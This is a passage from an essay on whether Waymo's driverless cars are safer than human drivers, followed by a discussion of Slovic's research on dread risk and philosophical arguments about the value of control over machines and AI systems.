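*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Nobody inside an empty car can get hurt, which probably explains part of the difference in injuries but not most of it, because crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off were also 82% less frequent, and airbags can go off in an empty car.

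Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles for a useful comparison of deaths. In the outside study, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be in about six over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. Even if the cars had been in only two, this could plausibly be luck, since a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time.

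So machine control has probably made these trips considerably safer on average. But we can learn little from the averages about a rare fault shared by many cars, and the San Francisco power cut showed that these cars can fail together. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the present system for collecting data isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

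### Why people confuse control with danger

A passenger may feel less safe in a driverless taxi than at the wheel, even after reading these figures. *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science* by the psychologist Paul Slovic, summarizes early research on such reactions. In one study, college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it twentieth, and their rankings followed annual deaths much more closely.

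The researchers also asked people to rate hazards on many characteristics, such as how familiar they were and whether people chose to face them. Ratings of some characteristics tended to rise and fall together. One group of these, which Slovic called "dread risk", included a perceived lack of control, dread and the potential for catastrophe. The higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted the government to regulate it. Lack of control is thus part of what makes something feel dangerous, which helps explain why people treat the two as the same.

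This reaction is partly reasonable, because people who can control a hazard can often reduce it, for example by slowing down on an icy road. A potential catastrophe can also deserve more concern than the average number of crashes suggests, as the two fleets show. But the feeling is an unreliable guide to how dangerous a particular machine is. Passengers can't steer a human driver's taxi either, but most people have had years to get used to human drivers.

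A correlation between ratings of dread and uncontrollability also does not show which causes the other. People may dread a hazard because they can't control it, or they may call it uncontrollable because they dread it. Either way, a survey that found widespread fear of an automated system would be evidence of how people see it, but only weak evidence of how often it hurts anyone.

### Loss of control without harm

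Someone might object that safety is the wrong test, because losing control can matter even if nobody gets hurt. Suppose an automated adviser chose a person's job, home and friends, and the person ended up as healthy, rich and cheerful as they would have been without it. The adviser posed no danger in the ordinary sense, but many people would still think the person had lost something important.

Nyholm supports this objection by arguing that people value some kinds of control for their own sake, not only for safety. Many philosophers have treated self-control as part of virtue or dignity. Martha Nussbaum's list of the capabilities that make up a good life includes control over one's environment, such as the right to take part in politics and to own property. People also admire a violinist's control over the instrument, although playing badly would endanger nobody.

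It seems clearer to limit "danger" to injury and damage, count the loss of control separately, and accept that people may reasonably give up some safety to keep control. If losing control were itself counted as a harm, the adviser would be dangerous, but the two notions would overlap by definition. It would then be hard to describe a system that keeps people safe by making their decisions for them.

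But not all control is worth keeping, because its value depends on who is controlling whom or what. Nyholm's clearest example is control over other people, which is usually bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. Even where control is good, people can want too much of it, as the expression "control freak" suggests.

Nyholm applies this to machines. If an AI system is an extension of its user's own agency, controlling it is a form of self-control and may be good in itself. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons, but thinks that complete control over one that looks and acts like a person could symbolize control over a human being, and that giving up that control could be unsafe. He therefore recommends not building such robots without a strong reason. Chin and colleagues note a reply by Vacek (2023), who suggests that limited but considerable control over AI systems is desirable.

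Some people enjoy driving and would miss it, as the violinist would miss playing. Others care only about choosing where to go, which they can still do in a driverless taxi. But a driver also has partial control over the safety of pedestrians, who did not agree to the risk and get none of the enjoyment. The pleasure of driving is therefore a weaker reason to keep driving manually on a crowded street than on an empty track.
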